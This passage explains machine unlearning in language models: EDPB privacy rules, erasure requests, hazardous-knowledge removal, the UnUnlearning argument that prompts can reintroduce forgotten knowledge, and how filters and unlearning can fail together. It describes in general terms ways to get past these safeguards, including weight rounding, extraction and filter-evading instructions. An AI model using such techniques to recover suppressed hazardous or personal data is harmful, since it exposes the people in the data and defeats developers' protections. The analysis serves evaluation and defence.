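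According to the EDPB, personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights even if the developer never intended the model to reveal it. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if each person in the data faces an insignificant risk of someone extracting their data directly from the model or obtaining it, deliberately or by accident, by asking questions. When assessing these risks, regulators should consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use. If a company can show that running the model involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation.

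Unlearning is unlikely to make a model anonymous in this sense. Removing one person's data leaves everyone else's in place. Output filters reduce the risk that the model reveals personal data when questioned, but not the risk of direct extraction. Rounding the weights brought back much of the unlearned text in the MUSE experiments. It is a common way to run a published model cheaply, so a regulator could reasonably count it among the likely means of recovering personal data. A model that only a company's employees can use may need less testing than a public one, but the EDPB still wants regulators to consider direct access to the model and accidental disclosure.

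Approximate methods are more likely to help a company that does not claim its model is anonymous. The GDPR lets a company use personal data for a "legitimate interest" if people's interests and rights do not outweigh it, and extra safeguards can affect that balance. The EDPB's examples of such safeguards include methods applied after training that "attempt to remove or suppress personal data", and letting people report that a model has repeated their data so that the company can try unlearning. An imperfect method can therefore count in a company's favour, but these safeguards must come on top of the company's legal duties.

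It is less clear whether approximate unlearning could satisfy an erasure request. If a company has used personal data unlawfully, a regulator can fine it or order it to erase part of the dataset. Where that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to delete the whole dataset or even the model, if this is proportionate. Regulators may consider what the company can do to put things right, and the cost and technical difficulty of doing so. This leaves some room for approximate methods, although the EDPB's example of such a remedy is retraining.

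The answer may also depend on why someone wants their data erased. If a woman objects that a company trained on her medical records without consent, stopping the model from repeating them does not address her complaint. If she is worried about what the model reveals, even retraining it without her records may not be enough. Bogen and colleagues describe how a user could give a retrained model public facts about a person, such as their address, and the model could infer something about the person's health from the records of similar people.

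European law has accepted suppression before. In 2019, the EU's highest court ruled on a request to remove search results about a person. Google had to hide the results in its versions for EU countries but did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. Bogen and colleagues expect regulators to judge suppression in language models by whether the company made a reasonable effort, which might include testing how hard the data is to extract.

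Such tests are hard for outsiders to run. The person who asked for erasure can prompt a hosted model but cannot inspect its weights. A regulator can demand documents, but it will rarely have a retrained model for comparison, because the company chose approximate unlearning to avoid making one. Much of the evidence will therefore come from the company.

The EDPB puts the burden of proof on the company. The company's records should show who tested the model, when, how and what they found. A successful test is evidence only that the model resists the attacks it covered. If the regulator cannot confirm from the records that the company took effective measures, it can find that the company failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance. A regulator would still need enough expertise to spot a weak test, such as one that looks for memorised text only at full precision.

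### Safety: who should have the full model?

For hazardous knowledge, whether unlearning is good enough depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights. A developer that hosts its own model can filter questions and answers, monitor for misuse and replace the model if it finds a flaw. Unlearning could provide some protection when a user gets past the filters.

A developer that hosts its model can also offer two versions of it. Li and colleagues, who created the WMDP benchmark, suggested serving the unlearned model to the public and the full model to approved specialists. A vaccine researcher, for instance, might get access after proving her identity and explaining her work. This would reduce the harm to legitimate users, which is considerable because the method Li and colleagues tested removed knowledge of introductory virology and much of computer security along with its targets.

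Approved access has drawbacks. Somebody has to decide who qualifies, and a nursing student with a basic question about viruses may not apply or qualify. The full model also still exists, so an attacker could steal its weights or use an approved person's account. And a developer could get much the same arrangement by running one model with a filter and switching the filter off for approved users, so unlearning is worth the extra work only if it stops requests that the filter misses.

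Developers that publish weights have the most to gain from unlearning, because they cannot take the model back or rely on filters. They could publish the unlearned version and keep the full one on their own servers, but this works only if the unlearning withstands further training, and with most methods it does not.

### Putting the knowledge back

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that even after perfect unlearning, users could still misuse a model by putting the forgotten knowledge back through the prompt. A language model can often perform a task absent from its training data if the prompt explains it, an ability known as in-context learning.

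Their example is a model that recognises six simple features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. It identifies a cat by its ears, eyes and tail, a tiger as a big striped cat, and a zebra as big, striped and galloping. Suppose a developer makes the model unlearn tigers completely. It can still recognise cats, and it needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras. A user can therefore describe a big striped cat, give it a new name and ask questions about it. The developer could prevent this only by removing features that the model needs for cats and zebras.

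Shumailov and colleagues write the general claim as

M̂(prompt + X̂) ≈ M(X̂)

Here M is the starting model, M̂ the unlearned model and X̂ the forgotten material. With a suitable prompt, the unlearned model responds to the material much as the starting model did. The same would be true of a model retrained without the material, since it would still have learned the features from other data.

They conclude that developers also need to filter prompts and answers, although filters have limits because whether a request is harmful can depend on its context. Refusals can also help an attacker by revealing which requests the developer considers dangerous. They argue only about controlling what a model can do, and explicitly leave out unlearning for privacy.

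*UnUnlearning* contains no experiments, but O'Brien and colleagues later found that models trained without hazardous documents could still use hazardous information when it appeared in the prompt. A user who already has the information sometimes gains little from the model, but others may not understand what they have, or may lack one part that the model can explain, as Bogen and colleagues point out. A model with a search tool can also find the information on its own.

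Inferring forgotten knowledge from permitted knowledge is harder because the model has to reason well enough to connect the two. Small models may fail at this where stronger ones succeed, so experiments on models with a few billion weights may underestimate the risk for the most capable systems.

Removing enough basic knowledge to prevent such deductions would also take it away from researchers and defenders. Bogen and colleagues describe a system that proposes molecules for new drugs but cannot determine by itself whether they are safe, which takes laboratory work and human trials. Even a harmless-looking answer may help someone with bad intentions. No forget set can separate harmful uses from legitimate ones, because both rely on the same knowledge.

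### One safeguard among several

Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever ensure full legal compliance, partly because removing data or suppressing answers doesn't control how people use the answers they get. They compare wanting a model that can do "everything but X" to wanting a personal computer that can run any program except harmful ones. A device as limited as a toaster can't help anyone design a weapon, but it has few other uses. They also think unlearning methods are unlikely to improve significantly soon.

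This is a strong case against relying on unlearning alone, but less so against using it at all. Bogen and colleagues accept that it can sometimes help alongside other measures, such as filters, licences and rules on acceptable use. They recommend that researchers test each method against the requirements of a particular law, and that judges and regulators ask whether a developer took reasonable steps rather than expect perfect results. Under this approach, a developer might remove someone's records from the data for its next model and suppress related answers in the meantime.

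Unlearning adds less to other safeguards when it fails on the same requests as they do. Suppose a filter misses 5% of harmful requests and an unlearned model gives a useful answer to 20% of harmful requests. If the failures are independent, only 1% of harmful requests succeed. But if every request that gets past the filter also defeats the unlearning, the figure stays at 5% and unlearning has added nothing. This is a real possibility, because instructions that get around filters can also bring back suppressed answers. A developer would therefore need to test the unlearned model on requests that the filter misses.
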